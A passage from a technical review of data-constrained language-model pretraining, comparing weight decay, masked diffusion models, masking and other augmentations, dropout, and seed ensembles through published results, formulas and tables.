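Kim and colleagues repeated their search on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens. The best weight decay rose with model size and fell with corpus size. When model and corpus grew in proportion, the best decay stayed at about 0.8 and the best number of epochs at about 16. For a model of a given size, a larger corpus allowed more epochs, which supports the disputed view that larger corpora can be repeated more times.

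Wang and Aitchison had proposed a rule that predicts both trends in decay. They found that the best memory, measured in epochs, stays roughly constant. If M is the number of steps in an epoch and τ is the best memory in epochs, then

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\eta\,M\,\tau}$$

Doubling the corpus doubles M, so the best decay halves. Wider models usually need a lower learning rate, so their decay has to rise to keep the product ηλ the same. Wang and Aitchison tested the effect of corpus size on image classifiers and on a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained the language model for about four epochs on a quarter, half and all of a web corpus. The best decay fell as the corpus grew, while the best memory, measured in epochs, stayed fairly stable. They report that experiments on both kinds of network also confirmed the prediction for model size.

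Kim and colleagues' settings roughly fit the rule. From 150M to 1.4B parameters, the tuned decay varies by a factor of four, but the memory only by a factor of two, between about 0.26 and 0.52 epochs. Part of the 32-fold increase in decay at the largest size compensates for a lower learning rate than the small models use. According to *GQA-μP* (2026), the best decay should not grow with model size if the software does not multiply the decay by the learning rate.

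Part of the increase may also have little to do with repetition. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that a weight decay of 0.1 is too low even at the customary 20 tokens per parameter. Of the values it tried, 0.5 was best for Llama 2-style models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and 1.0 was best for one with 4 billion. Longer training lowered the best value. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) likewise makes decay inversely proportional to training length, using the convention that leaves out the learning rate. It also found that reducing decay during training consistently beats keeping it constant. Kim and colleagues did not include a decreasing decay in their search.

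The best weight decay rises as the text is repeated more. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), this effect was especially strong in small models, and the best decay was as high as 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also trained ordinary left-to-right models on repeated text, with decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Results improved with each increase, and 0.1 failed to prevent overfitting.

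Training on more fresh text therefore requires a longer memory and weaker decay, while making more passes over the same text requires stronger decay. A rule based only on the total number of training steps would miss this difference. Wang and Aitchison's experiments on corpus size cannot show how to set decay when the number of epochs changes, because they kept that number the same within each comparison, so a memory that was constant in epochs was also a constant share of the run.

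### What strong decay costs

Lovelace and colleagues measured the benefits and harms of weight decay separately. They trained a similar grid of models at each of four weight decay values, with all other settings the same, and fitted their scaling law to each grid. The table gives the law's overfitting coefficient P and its floor, which is the loss it predicts for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited fresh text.

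| Weight decay | Overfitting coefficient P | Fitted floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts P by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 cuts P by a factor of 29. But stronger decay raises the floor. With a single epoch on plentiful text, a decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget.

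The best weight decay therefore rises with compute. For 200 million unique tokens, their law predicts that a decay of 0.5 becomes better than 0.1 at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP, 1.0 becomes best at 3.8 × 10^18, and 3.0 becomes best at 1.6 × 10^19. With 400 million tokens, 1.0 becomes best only at 1.4 × 10^19, and 3.0 is never best within the range they studied.

They checked the prediction for 0.1 and 1.0 by training the model and epoch count that the law recommended for each. The table gives perplexity:

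| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Decay 0.1 | Decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3 × 10^18 | 23.4 (350M, 6 epochs) | 22.9 (350M, 6 epochs) |
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | 22.9 (700M, 5 epochs) | 21.7 (550M, 6 epochs) |
| 250M | 1 × 10^19 | 23.1 (3B, 2 epochs) | 20.3 (1B, 6 epochs) |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | 18.5 (700M, 5 epochs) | 18.8 (830M, 4 epochs) |
| 500M | 3 × 10^19 | 18.2 (5B, 2 epochs) | 16.6 (2.5B, 4 epochs) |

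Weight decays of 0.1 and 1.0 do about equally well near the predicted crossovers, at 3 × 10^18 FLOP for the smaller corpus and 10^19 FLOP for the larger. With more compute, the stronger decay does better. On 250 million tokens, perplexity at a decay of 0.1 barely changes as compute more than triples, while at 1.0 it falls from 22.9 to 20.3.

The same fits explain why stronger weight decay allows more epochs. For 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens, the simple version of the law predicts that the best number of epochs is 7.4 with a decay of 0.1 and about 14 with a decay of 1.0. In Kim and colleagues' search, the best number rose from 8 to 16.

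With strong decay, the loss also comes closer to levelling off as Muennighoff and colleagues assumed in 2023. Their formula explains 58% of the variation in Lovelace and colleagues' repeated-text runs at a decay of 0.1, and 95% at 1.0. This supports their suspicion that poor regularisation caused much of the rise in loss.

The decay values in the two studies are not directly comparable because Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0002 and used smaller batches. With these settings, an epoch over 200 million tokens takes about 3,050 steps, and a decay of 1.0 gives a memory of 1.6 epochs, six times as long as that of Kim and colleagues' tuned 300M model. Even a decay of 3.0 gives about half an epoch. Lovelace and colleagues' "strong" setting is therefore mild compared with Kim and colleagues', and the 70% reduction does not measure the full effect of the regularised recipe.

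Strong decay may also do less harm when the other settings are tuned with it. Lovelace and colleagues lower the learning rate to 10% of its peak instead of zero, which leaves some of the late noise in the parameters. That could explain part of the higher floor, and perhaps some of the disagreement with *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* about the best decay for fresh text.

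## Masking and other noise in the training text

Strong weight decay is one way to limit memorisation. Another is to change the text on every pass, so that the model rarely trains on the same prediction problem twice. Interest in this approach grew in 2025, when two teams reported that diffusion language models, which train on randomly masked text, beat ordinary models on a small, repeated corpus.

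### Training a masked diffusion model

An ordinary (autoregressive) language model works from left to right, whereas a masked diffusion model fills in blanks. For each training sequence, the software draws a masking ratio r at random between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a special mask symbol with probability r. The network sees the remaining tokens on both sides of every gap and predicts the missing ones. For a sequence x of T tokens with masked copy x̃, the loss is

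$$L_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{r,\tilde x}\left[\frac{1}{rT}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} -\ln p(x_i \mid \tilde x)\right]$$

Dividing by rT, the expected number of masked tokens, gives light and heavy masking equal weight. The model generates new text by starting from a row of masks and filling them in over a series of steps.

The software draws new masks each time a sequence comes up. A sequence of 2,048 tokens has 2^2048 possible masked versions, so in practice the model gets a new one in every epoch. A left-to-right model gets the same 2,048 prediction problems in every epoch.

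This variety makes training slower. On average the software masks only half the tokens, so each pass gives the model about half as many predictions to learn from, and the model must learn to predict from text with gaps anywhere. Earlier single-epoch studies found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss, which is not a drawback when compute is unlimited.

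### The case for diffusion on repeated text

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 left-to-right models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of C4, for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best left-to-right model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting. They also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for the value of repeated data. The constant R\*, which is larger when that value decays more slowly, was about 31 for left-to-right models and about 500 for diffusion models.

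Diffusion models did worse than autoregressive models at small compute budgets and did better only above a threshold of compute. That threshold grew in proportion to the corpus size to the power 2.17, so doubling the corpus raises it about 4.5-fold.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, judging mainly by benchmark tasks. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens roughly matched a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion. The crossover came earlier for larger models and later for larger corpora. In runs of up to 1,000 epochs, diffusion models eventually overfit if the corpus was small enough and the model large enough.

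Both teams used the customary weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Their left-to-right baseline was therefore close to the standard recipe.

### Why the diffusion loss is an upper bound

A left-to-right model's loss is exact, because multiplying its predictions in order gives the probability of the whole text. A diffusion model can fill in the same text in any order, and different orders generally give different probabilities. If the model picks an order at random and fills in one token at a time, the probability of the text is the average over all orders, which is far too many to compute. The diffusion loss averages the logarithms instead, and for any order σ drawn at random

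$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[p_\sigma(x)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[-\ln p_\sigma(x)\big]$$

Suppose there were only two orders, which give a text probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05. The average probability is 0.125, so the true loss is 2.08 nats. Averaging the two orders' losses instead gives 2.30 nats. The two results are equal only if every order gives the text the same probability.

The loss of 3.55 for Prabhudesai and colleagues' best diffusion model is an upper bound, so the model's true loss is also below the 3.71 it was compared with. When the diffusion figure is the higher of the two, the comparison is inconclusive unless the gap is larger than the difference between the bound and the true loss, and that difference is unknown.

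### The re-test with strong weight decay

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026) repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens of DCLM and added strong weight decay. The left-to-right models followed Kim and colleagues' regularised recipe, with a weight decay of 0.8 for the smallest model and 1.6 for the other two. The diffusion models took over those decay values and otherwise kept Prabhudesai and colleagues' settings. The table gives validation loss:

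| Training | 140M | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Left-to-right, strong decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

At a weight decay of 0.1, diffusion models have lower loss than left-to-right models at every size, as the 2025 papers reported. But the largest diffusion model does worse than the middle one, and its loss was lowest at epoch 141 of a planned 500, so it too was overfitting. Strong weight decay lowers its loss by 0.29 nats. When both kinds of model use strong weight decay, the left-to-right models have lower loss at every size.

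Weight decay accounts for only part of the improvement in the left-to-right models. At a decay of 0.1, their learning rate was fixed at 0.0002 and only the number of epochs was tuned. The regularised runs used learning rates 5 to 15 times higher. For the diffusion models, only the decay changed, so their improvement is a cleaner measure of its effect.

The 2025 result therefore holds against the usual recipe, but it no longer shows that diffusion learns more from scarce text than a well-regularised left-to-right model. The re-test does not show that left-to-right training is better either. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, nobody had tuned the learning rate for them, and the gap shrinks from 0.11 nats at 140M parameters to 0.02 at 664M, so a tuned diffusion model with a billion parameters might well do better. The re-test also covers only 100 million tokens, a tenth of the corpus in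 most of Ni and colleagues' runs.

Ni and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They argued that their settings came from years of work on left-to-right models and so probably understated diffusion's advantage. They also tried masking a fixed share of a left-to-right model's input, from 10% to 90%. Masking 10% helped most, but the model still fell well short of diffusion. These models also had weak weight decay, so the experiment doesn't refute the re-test.

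An ablation in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* suggests that masking is the main source of diffusion's advantage. The paper compared three 0.6-billion-parameter models over 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens: an ordinary left-to-right model, a full diffusion model, and a left-to-right model with diffusion-style random masks on its input. The last two had nearly identical curves and neither overfitted, so predicting in any order, with context from both sides, added little in this experiment. A left-to-right model with a weight decay of 0.5 and no masking scored higher than both on benchmarks.

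One network can also be trained on both objectives. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, trained 50 models with 470 million parameters on different mixtures of left-to-right and diffusion training. With 128 passes over about 250 million tokens, the best mixture was one-eighth left-to-right and scored about twice as high on benchmarks as left-to-right training alone. For heavily repeated text, they recommend choosing the mixture so that left-to-right training makes about 16 passes over the corpus. But they kept weight decay at 0.1, so stronger decay might have produced part of this gain, too.

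### Masked-input regularisation

If masking and weight decay both prevent overfitting, a developer who already uses strong decay may gain nothing from masking. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested this with a method it calls masked-input regularisation. The model remains an ordinary left-to-right one, and the only change is an extra term in the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{next}}(x) + \lambda\, L_{\text{next}}(\tilde x)$$

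For each sequence, the software draws a masking ratio between 0 and 0.5 and masks that fraction of the tokens in a copy. The network predicts the next token at every position, once from the clean text and once from the masked copy. The training loss adds the masked copy's loss, weighted by λ = 0.4, to the clean text's loss (λ here is not weight decay). This takes two forward passes per batch, which roughly doubles the compute per step. The finished model runs on unmasked text and needs no more compute than one trained without masking.

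The masked runs were compared with a strong baseline and reused its settings: a tuned learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, plus a dropout rate of 0.1. Because the number of epochs was already tuned, training the baseline for longer on the same text would not have given it the same benefit.

On 100 million tokens of web text, masking lowered the loss at all five model sizes and with all five random seeds. The average gain was about 0.006 nats at 72M parameters and about 0.03 at 664M and 1.4B. At 1.4B the mean loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317, a 3% drop in perplexity. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* estimates that on slightly larger corpora, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

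At 664M parameters, switching from the weakly regularised recipe to the strong one lowered the loss by 0.45 nats, and adding masking lowered it by another 0.03. Masking therefore improves large models even when they are trained with strong decay, but by less than a tenth of the gain from the stronger recipe.

With the same settings, masking also helped on 100 million tokens from Stack-V2, a corpus that is mostly code. The gains ranged from 0.008 to 0.020 nats. They didn't grow steadily with model size, and the largest was for the 257M model.

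#### Which tokens improve

To find where the gain came from, the study compared the two 1.4B models token by token on 10 million tokens of validation text. The masked model's loss was at least 1 nat lower on 6.61% of tokens, meaning that it gave the correct token at least 2.7 times as much probability. Its loss was at least 1 nat higher on 5.41%, so the average gain is the small net result of many differences in both directions.

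Among the 0.1% of tokens where masking helped most, 63% continued a word or part of a word, 16% were in non-English or transliterated text, and 12% were punctuation. The correct token was often a common one, such as "of" or a comma, that followed an unusual context, such as a rare name or garbled web text. In one case, the correct token was the bracket closing a Japanese gloss, but the baseline predicted more Japanese.

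This fits the idea that masking makes a model less dependent on the exact wording before a token. It is weak evidence, though, because the predictions of any two separately trained models will differ most in odd contexts. The tokens where the baseline did much better would make a useful comparison.

#### A toy model of memorisation

The study also offers a simplified mathematical account. Each training example has a context C that identifies it uniquely, general features S that also occur in new text, and a label of +1 or −1 to predict. The model's score is

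$$w\cdot\phi(C) + b\cdot S$$

where φ(C) is a set of features that lets the model recognise the example. The weights w memorise examples, and the weights b learn the general pattern. Training penalises large values of both.

A larger model has more features for telling examples apart, so it can fit the whole training set through w with almost no penalty. Ordinary training then leaves b close to zero. The contexts in new text are unfamiliar, so the memorised part contributes nothing and the model predicts no better than chance.

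With masking ratio r, masking hides C and leaves S visible with probability r(1 − r), which averages one-sixth over r between 0 and 0.5. In those cases only b can lower the loss, so b stays above zero in the useful direction however large the model becomes. The paper proves that this lowers the loss on new text under some conditions on the data.

The toy model explains why larger models gain more from masking, but it keeps the penalty on w fixed as the model grows. The regularised recipe raises weight decay with model size, which would make the penalty on memorising large again. The theorem therefore describes masking with weak regularisation better than it describes the experiment, where masking still helped even with strong weight decay. Masking in the toy model also hides the whole identifying context at once, whereas masking single tokens usually leaves enough of a passage for the model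 to recognise it.

### Replacing, reversing and looking further ahead

Masking is only one way to vary the text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, training a left-to-right model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text. They altered the text only during training and measured validation loss on ordinary next-token prediction.

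Besides masking, the experiments included replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, while the model still had to predict the original text. Another method reversed half of the sequences. "Fill-in-the-middle" training moved the middle of a passage to the end, so that the model read both sides before predicting it. In offset prediction, the model predicted a token up to five places ahead. In the weighted version, it still predicted the next token in about 64% of sequences.

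| Change during training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 5% at random | 3.912 | 20 |
| Replace 15% at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replace 30% at random | 3.865 | 44 |
| Reverse half the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Fill-in-the-middle, half the sequences | 3.947 | 16 |
| Offset up to 5, all equally likely | 4.016 | 32 |
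| Offset up to 5, mostly the next token | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% + weighted offset | 3.995 | 44 |
| Reverse half + weighted offset | 3.841 | 44 |
| Replace 5% + reverse half + weighted offset | 3.805 | 68 |

Replacing words with random ones worked better than masking them at the same rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a mask symbol shows the model where a word is missing, whereas a wrong word forces it to judge from context which words to trust. Mask symbols also never appear in the evaluation text.

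Fill-in-the-middle lowered the minimum loss by 0.07 nats, although the paper describes it as giving no benefit. It did not delay overfitting, and by epoch 40 its loss was higher than the baseline's.

Some of the methods interfered with each other when combined. Offset prediction, which predicts several tokens ahead, depends on the nearby words, and replacing 15% of them removed most of its gain. But at a replacement rate of 5%, all three methods together lowered the loss by 0.21 nats. These figures come from training at a constant learning rate. Lowering the learning rate at the end reduced the loss of the 15% combination from 3.995 to 3.909, so part of the apparent interference was noise that a falling learning rate averages out. The best combination was still ahead, with a loss of 3.792 compared with 4.000 for the baseline.

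The value of reversed text fits an earlier experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues. They trained left-to-right models on each sequence in its normal order and in up to 15 shuffled orders. Loss fell as they added orders, and with all 16 it came close to the loss of diffusion models. Masking the input of left-to-right models had not helped in their tests, so they concluded that diffusion models do better because they learn many orders. But masking did help left-to-right models in four other studies. The results may differ because Prabhudesai and colleagues blocked attention to the chosen tokens instead of inserting a mask symbol.

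Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual value, so strong decay alone may achieve most of their 0.21-nat gain. Masking 15% of tokens gained them 0.105 nats. In the study of masked-input regularisation, a model of similar size (140M) trained on a similar corpus with strong decay gained only 0.003 nats from masking. The two methods of masking differ, but the contrast suggests that in small models masking mostly replaces weight decay. No one has tested whether reversal and offset prediction add more than masking does to a model trained with strong decay.

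### Dropout

Dropout adds noise inside the network. At each training step, it sets a random fraction p of some internal values to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps each value's expected size the same. After training, the model uses all of its values. Like masking, dropout makes the computation slightly different each time a passage is repeated.

The effect of dropout depends on where in the model it is applied. A transformer layer has an attention part, which gathers information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, a dropout rate of 0.1 in the attention part stopped validation loss from rising but hardly improved benchmark results. In the feed-forward part, rates of 0.1 and 0.3 substantially improved both validation loss and benchmark results, but 0.5 was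 too high. The model with a feed-forward dropout rate of 0.1 had the best benchmark average in the study, ahead of both diffusion and a weight decay of 0.5. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit from dropout, but they applied it only to attention, at rates of 0.25 or more.

Ni and colleagues found that dropout helped left-to-right models but did not bring them level with diffusion models. Their corpus was a third of the size, which by their own results favours diffusion. None of these experiments combined dropout with a tuned weight decay. The runs with masked-input regularisation used both, but all had a dropout rate of 0.1, so they don't measure dropout's contribution.

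## Averaging the predictions of independently trained models

Weight decay, masking and dropout limit overfitting within a single model. Ensembling trains several models on the same text and averages their predictions, which cancels some of the errors the models do not share. Kim and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower validation loss than their fitted curve predicts for one regularised model of unlimited size.

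### How the averaging works

Every member of the ensemble trains on the whole corpus, with the same architecture and settings. The members differ only in their random seeds, which determine the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data.

At each position, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total. An ensemble averages the members' logits first and then does the same. A token's logit is its log-probability plus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary, and the division removes the constant. Averaging logits therefore gives the same result as averaging log-probabilities and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. For K members with probabilities p₁ to p_K,

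$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)^{1/K}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x}\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)^{1/K}$$

The product is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for token x, and Z is the sum of these means over the vocabulary. Taking the negative logarithm for the correct token y gives the ensemble's loss:

$$-\ln \bar p(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(-\ln p_k(y)\big) + \ln Z$$

The first term is the mean loss of the members. The second term, ln Z, is never positive because Z is at most 1. Z is a sum of geometric means, each of which is at most the ordinary mean of the same probabilities, and those ordinary means add up to 1. Z equals 1 only if all members give identical probabilities. At every position, the ensemble's loss is therefore lower than the members' mean loss by −ln Z.

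This gain measures how much the members disagree. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls it diversity and expresses it as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ensemble to its members. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The gain does not depend on which token is correct.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. One member gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5. The geometric means are 0.671 and 0.224, so Z is 0.894, and dividing by Z gives 0.75 and 0.25. The gain is −ln 0.894, or 0.112 nats. The table compares this with averaging the probabilities themselves, which gives 0.70 and 0.30:

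| Correct token | Loss of first member | Loss of second member | Mean loss | Loss with averaged log-probabilities | Loss with averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.399 | 0.288 | 0.357 |
| B | 2.303 | 0.693 | 1.498 | 1.386 | 1.204 |

Averaging log-probabilities gives a loss 0.112 nats below the models' mean loss in both rows. Averaging probabilities gives a loss 0.043 nats below the mean if A is correct and 0.294 nats below it if B is. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves that averaging probabilities also never gives a loss above the models' mean, but that the gain depends on the correct answer.

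Neither method is always better. In this example, averaging log-probabilities gives the lower expected loss if A is correct more than about 73% of the time. The methods differ most when one member gives a token almost no probability. The geometric mean is then close to zero, while the ordinary mean of two members is at least half the other member's probability. Kim et al. and Yang et al. both average logits.

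The identity guarantees that the ensemble's loss is lower than the average loss of its members, but not that it is lower than the best member's. When A is correct, for example, the first member's loss is 0.105 and the ensemble's is 0.288. This distinction matters little over a whole validation set, because models that differ only in their seeds have almost the same loss. Kim and colleagues measured a standard deviation in loss of only 0.008 nats between runs of 300M models.

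### More models or a larger one?

Kim and colleagues first built ensembles of 300M-parameter models using the settings that were best for a single such model, 16 epochs and a weight decay of 1.6. One of these models had a loss of 3.57. As they added members, the loss fell towards an asymptote of 3.34, and the remaining gap shrank roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of members. An ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43, the asymptote for a single regularised model as its size increases.

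Both recipes approach their limits at about the same rate, since the gap for a single model shrinks roughly as 1/N. The advantage of ensembling is its lower limit.

At finite sizes, the comparison depends on whether parameters or training compute are held equal. Two 300M models have as many parameters as one 600M model. If the gap shrinks exactly as 1/K, the pair has a loss of about 3.46, whereas the fitted curve for single models gives about 3.51 at 600M. But the 300M models train for 16 epochs and the 600M model for 8, so the pair takes twice as much training compute.

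The 1.4B model is a closer match in compute, taking about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train and reaching a loss of about 3.47. An ensemble of two 300M models takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP and does about as well, while an ensemble of three takes 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP and reaches about 3.42. On these estimates, ensembling starts to outperform training a single model at roughly the compute used for the largest single model in the main experiments. Training every member from scratch may also be wasteful, since *q0* (2026) reports matching a strong ensemble baseline with far fewer epochs.

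Yang and colleagues compared ensembles with larger models at equal compute. They trained four models on 100 million tokens, each with 85 million parameters, not counting the token tables, and averaged their predictions. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 nats lower than that of a single model twice as wide as each member, with four times as many parameters. Across several member sizes, ensembles of four beat the corresponding wider or deeper model by 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

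However, these models were trained without weight decay, which puts the larger single model at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues counted 40 epochs of training compute for every model and used its best checkpoint, but their largest models started to overfit after about 6 epochs, so the remaining epochs did not help them. Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay of the larger models, which makes their comparison a harder test of ensembling.

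*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also compares the gain from pooling models with the gain from using the same compute for one larger model. This is the relevant comparison for a developer with limited compute. With unlimited compute, the only relevant comparison is between the levels of performance the two approaches converge to as compute grows.

### Why the gap shrinks as 1/K

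At any position, a member's logits can be split into the average over all possible seeds, m, and a random part that depends on the seed. Averaging K members leaves m unchanged and divides the variance of the random part by K. The loss is a convex function of the logits, so random deviations from m raise it on average, by an amount roughly proportional to their variance. Yang and colleagues derive the expected loss of the ensemble as

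$$\ell(m, y) + \frac{1}{2K}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)\,\Sigma\Big] + \text{smaller terms}$$

Here ℓ(m, y) is the loss of a model whose logits are m, p is the vector of probabilities that m gives, and Σ is the covariance of the logits across seeds. The matrix in round brackets is the curvature of the loss, and the trace, tr, sums the diagonal entries of its product with Σ.

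With two tokens, the middle term simplifies to p(1 − p)s²/2K, where p is now the probability of A and s² is the variance of the difference between the two logits. In the example above, the difference is 2.20 for one member and zero for the other. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the variance is 1.21. With p = 0.75 and K = 1, the formula gives an added loss of 0.113 nats, close to the exact gain of 0.112 nats from averaging the two members.

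If the gap to an infinitely large ensemble shrinks as 1/K, an ensemble of K models achieves 1 − 1/K of the possible gain, which is half for two models, two-thirds for three and seven-eighths for eight. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* corrects for this in pairs and triples of models by dividing the spread between members by 1 − 1/K before fitting a curve to it.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction with ensembles of up to 20 members, each with 85 million parameters, trained on 20 million tokens. The fitted exponents were close to 1. The part of the loss that averaging can remove stayed nearly constant for the first 1,000 steps (between six and seven epochs), then grew about tenfold by epoch 40. So as the members overfit, their predictions differ more, and averaging them reduces the loss more.

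### Why the members should overfit

The best settings for a single model are not the best for members of a large ensemble. Kim and colleagues varied the weight decay and number of epochs of their 300M-parameter members, built ensembles of one to five, and fitted a curve of loss against ensemble size for each combination of settings. The ranking of the settings changed with the number of members. Doubling the epochs to 32 and halving the weight decay to 0.8 gave the lowest asymptote, reducing it from 3.34 to 3.27.

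With these settings, a single member has a loss of 3.71, which is 0.14 nats worse than the best 300M model. The table compares the two kinds of ensemble. The first and last rows are published figures, and the rows between are calculated assuming that the gap shrinks exactly as 1/K.

| Members | Loss with 16 epochs, decay 1.6 | Loss with 32 epochs, decay 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 3.49 |
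| 3 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.38 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| Unlimited | 3.34 | 3.27 |

The only published loss for eight members with the second settings is 3.32, so the 1/K assumption is good enough here. The two sets of settings do about equally well with three members. A developer who plans to average only two models should train each with the settings that are best for a single model.

The loss identity explains the trade-off. Longer training with weaker decay raises the members' mean loss by 0.14 nats, but it also raises the maximum gain from averaging by 0.21 nats, from 0.23 to 0.44. A small ensemble achieves too little of that extra gain to offset its members' higher loss.

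More disagreement between members does not always improve the ensemble, though. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* points out that changes which make members more diverse often also change their individual quality, so the ensemble can get better or worse. Members trained for hundreds of epochs without weight decay would presumably disagree even more, but their mean loss could rise faster than the gain from averaging them.

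Kim and colleagues could not repeat their full hyperparameter search for ensembles, because testing each combination of settings requires training several models. They checked the neighbouring settings for members of 150M, 300M and 600M parameters on 200 million tokens. At all three sizes, the best ensemble had twice the epochs, half the weight decay and the same learning rate as the best single model. They then applied this rule elsewhere, and the only exception among the ensembles they trained was for 1.4B members on 200 million tokens, where halving the weight decay did not give the lowest asymptote. These members are the largest relative to their corpus, so they may need stronger regularisation.

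Yang and colleagues saw a similar shift without any weight decay. Across six model configurations, the best number of training epochs grew in proportion to the number of ensemble members raised to the power 0.27. Each member of a four-model ensemble should therefore train for about 45% more epochs than a model used alone.

### Enlarging the members as well

Kim and colleagues' joint recipe predicts the loss of an ensemble as both the number of members and their size go to infinity. For each of the four model sizes, they trained up to five members, fitted a curve to the ensemble's loss as the number of members increased, and calculated the curve's asymptote. They then fitted a second curve to the four asymptotes to extrapolate to unlimited model size.

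The result for 200 million tokens was 3.17, a perplexity of 23.8. The three limits reached by adding members can be compared with the single-model recipes:

| Recipe | Best or limiting loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best model | 3.75 | 42.5 |
| Regularised recipe, unlimited size | 3.43 | 30.9 |
| Unlimited 300M members, settings for a single model | 3.34 | 28.2 |
| Unlimited 300M members, settings for an ensemble | 3.27 | 26.3 |
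| Joint recipe, unlimited members of unlimited size | 3.17 | 23.8 |

The last figure is the least certain, because it extrapolates from four points that are themselves extrapolations. The largest ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch had five members of 1.4 billion parameters each, or 7 billion in total. Even without extrapolating to a limit, this ensemble was a clear improvement on the standard recipe, which would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. The largest of Yang and colleagues' later ensembles was smaller, with 20 members of 85 million parameters each, or 1.7 billion in total, excluding the token tables.

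Adding more models to an ensemble cannot make up for models that are too small. The asymptote for ensembles of 150M models was higher than 3.43, the predicted limit for a single large model, so even an unlimited number of them would do worse. In the formula for the expected loss, averaging removes the random part of the logits but leaves ℓ(m, y). If no 150M model can learn some pattern in the text, averaging many of them will not capture it either.

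In Yang and colleagues' experiments, averaging helped about as much when the members were larger. Their fitted loss curve for four-member ensembles is about 0.15 nats below the curve for single models with the same total number of parameters, and the two are nearly parallel. The loss above their estimated floor is proportional to the total number of parameters raised to the power −0.022 for the ensembles and −0.024 for the single models. Because these exponents are so small and the members had only 11 to 170 million parameters, the curves are weak evidence about much larger models.

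### Where the members' differences come from

To separate the effects of the initial parameters and the text order, Kim and colleagues trained three groups of five 300M models: one varying both, one varying only the initial parameters, and one varying only the text order. The standard deviations of the loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 nats respectively. Five models per group are too few to rank the two sources, but either alone produced about as much variation as both together.

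The same was broadly true of the ensembles. Varying just the initial parameters or just the order gave most of the benefit of varying both, and varying the order helped somewhat more. Kim and colleagues concluded that further sources of randomness would add little and did not explore them in depth.

Averaging the predictions of models with almost the same loss can lower the loss by up to 0.23 nats. This is possible because the loss is an average over millions of tokens, and two models with the same average can make their largest errors on different tokens.

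Yang and colleagues also compared ensembles whose members all read the text in the same order with ensembles whose members each read it in their own order. The gap to the limit shrank as about 1/K in both cases. They fitted a separate limit for each kind of ensemble because averaging cannot remove the effect of an order that all members share.

### Training the members together

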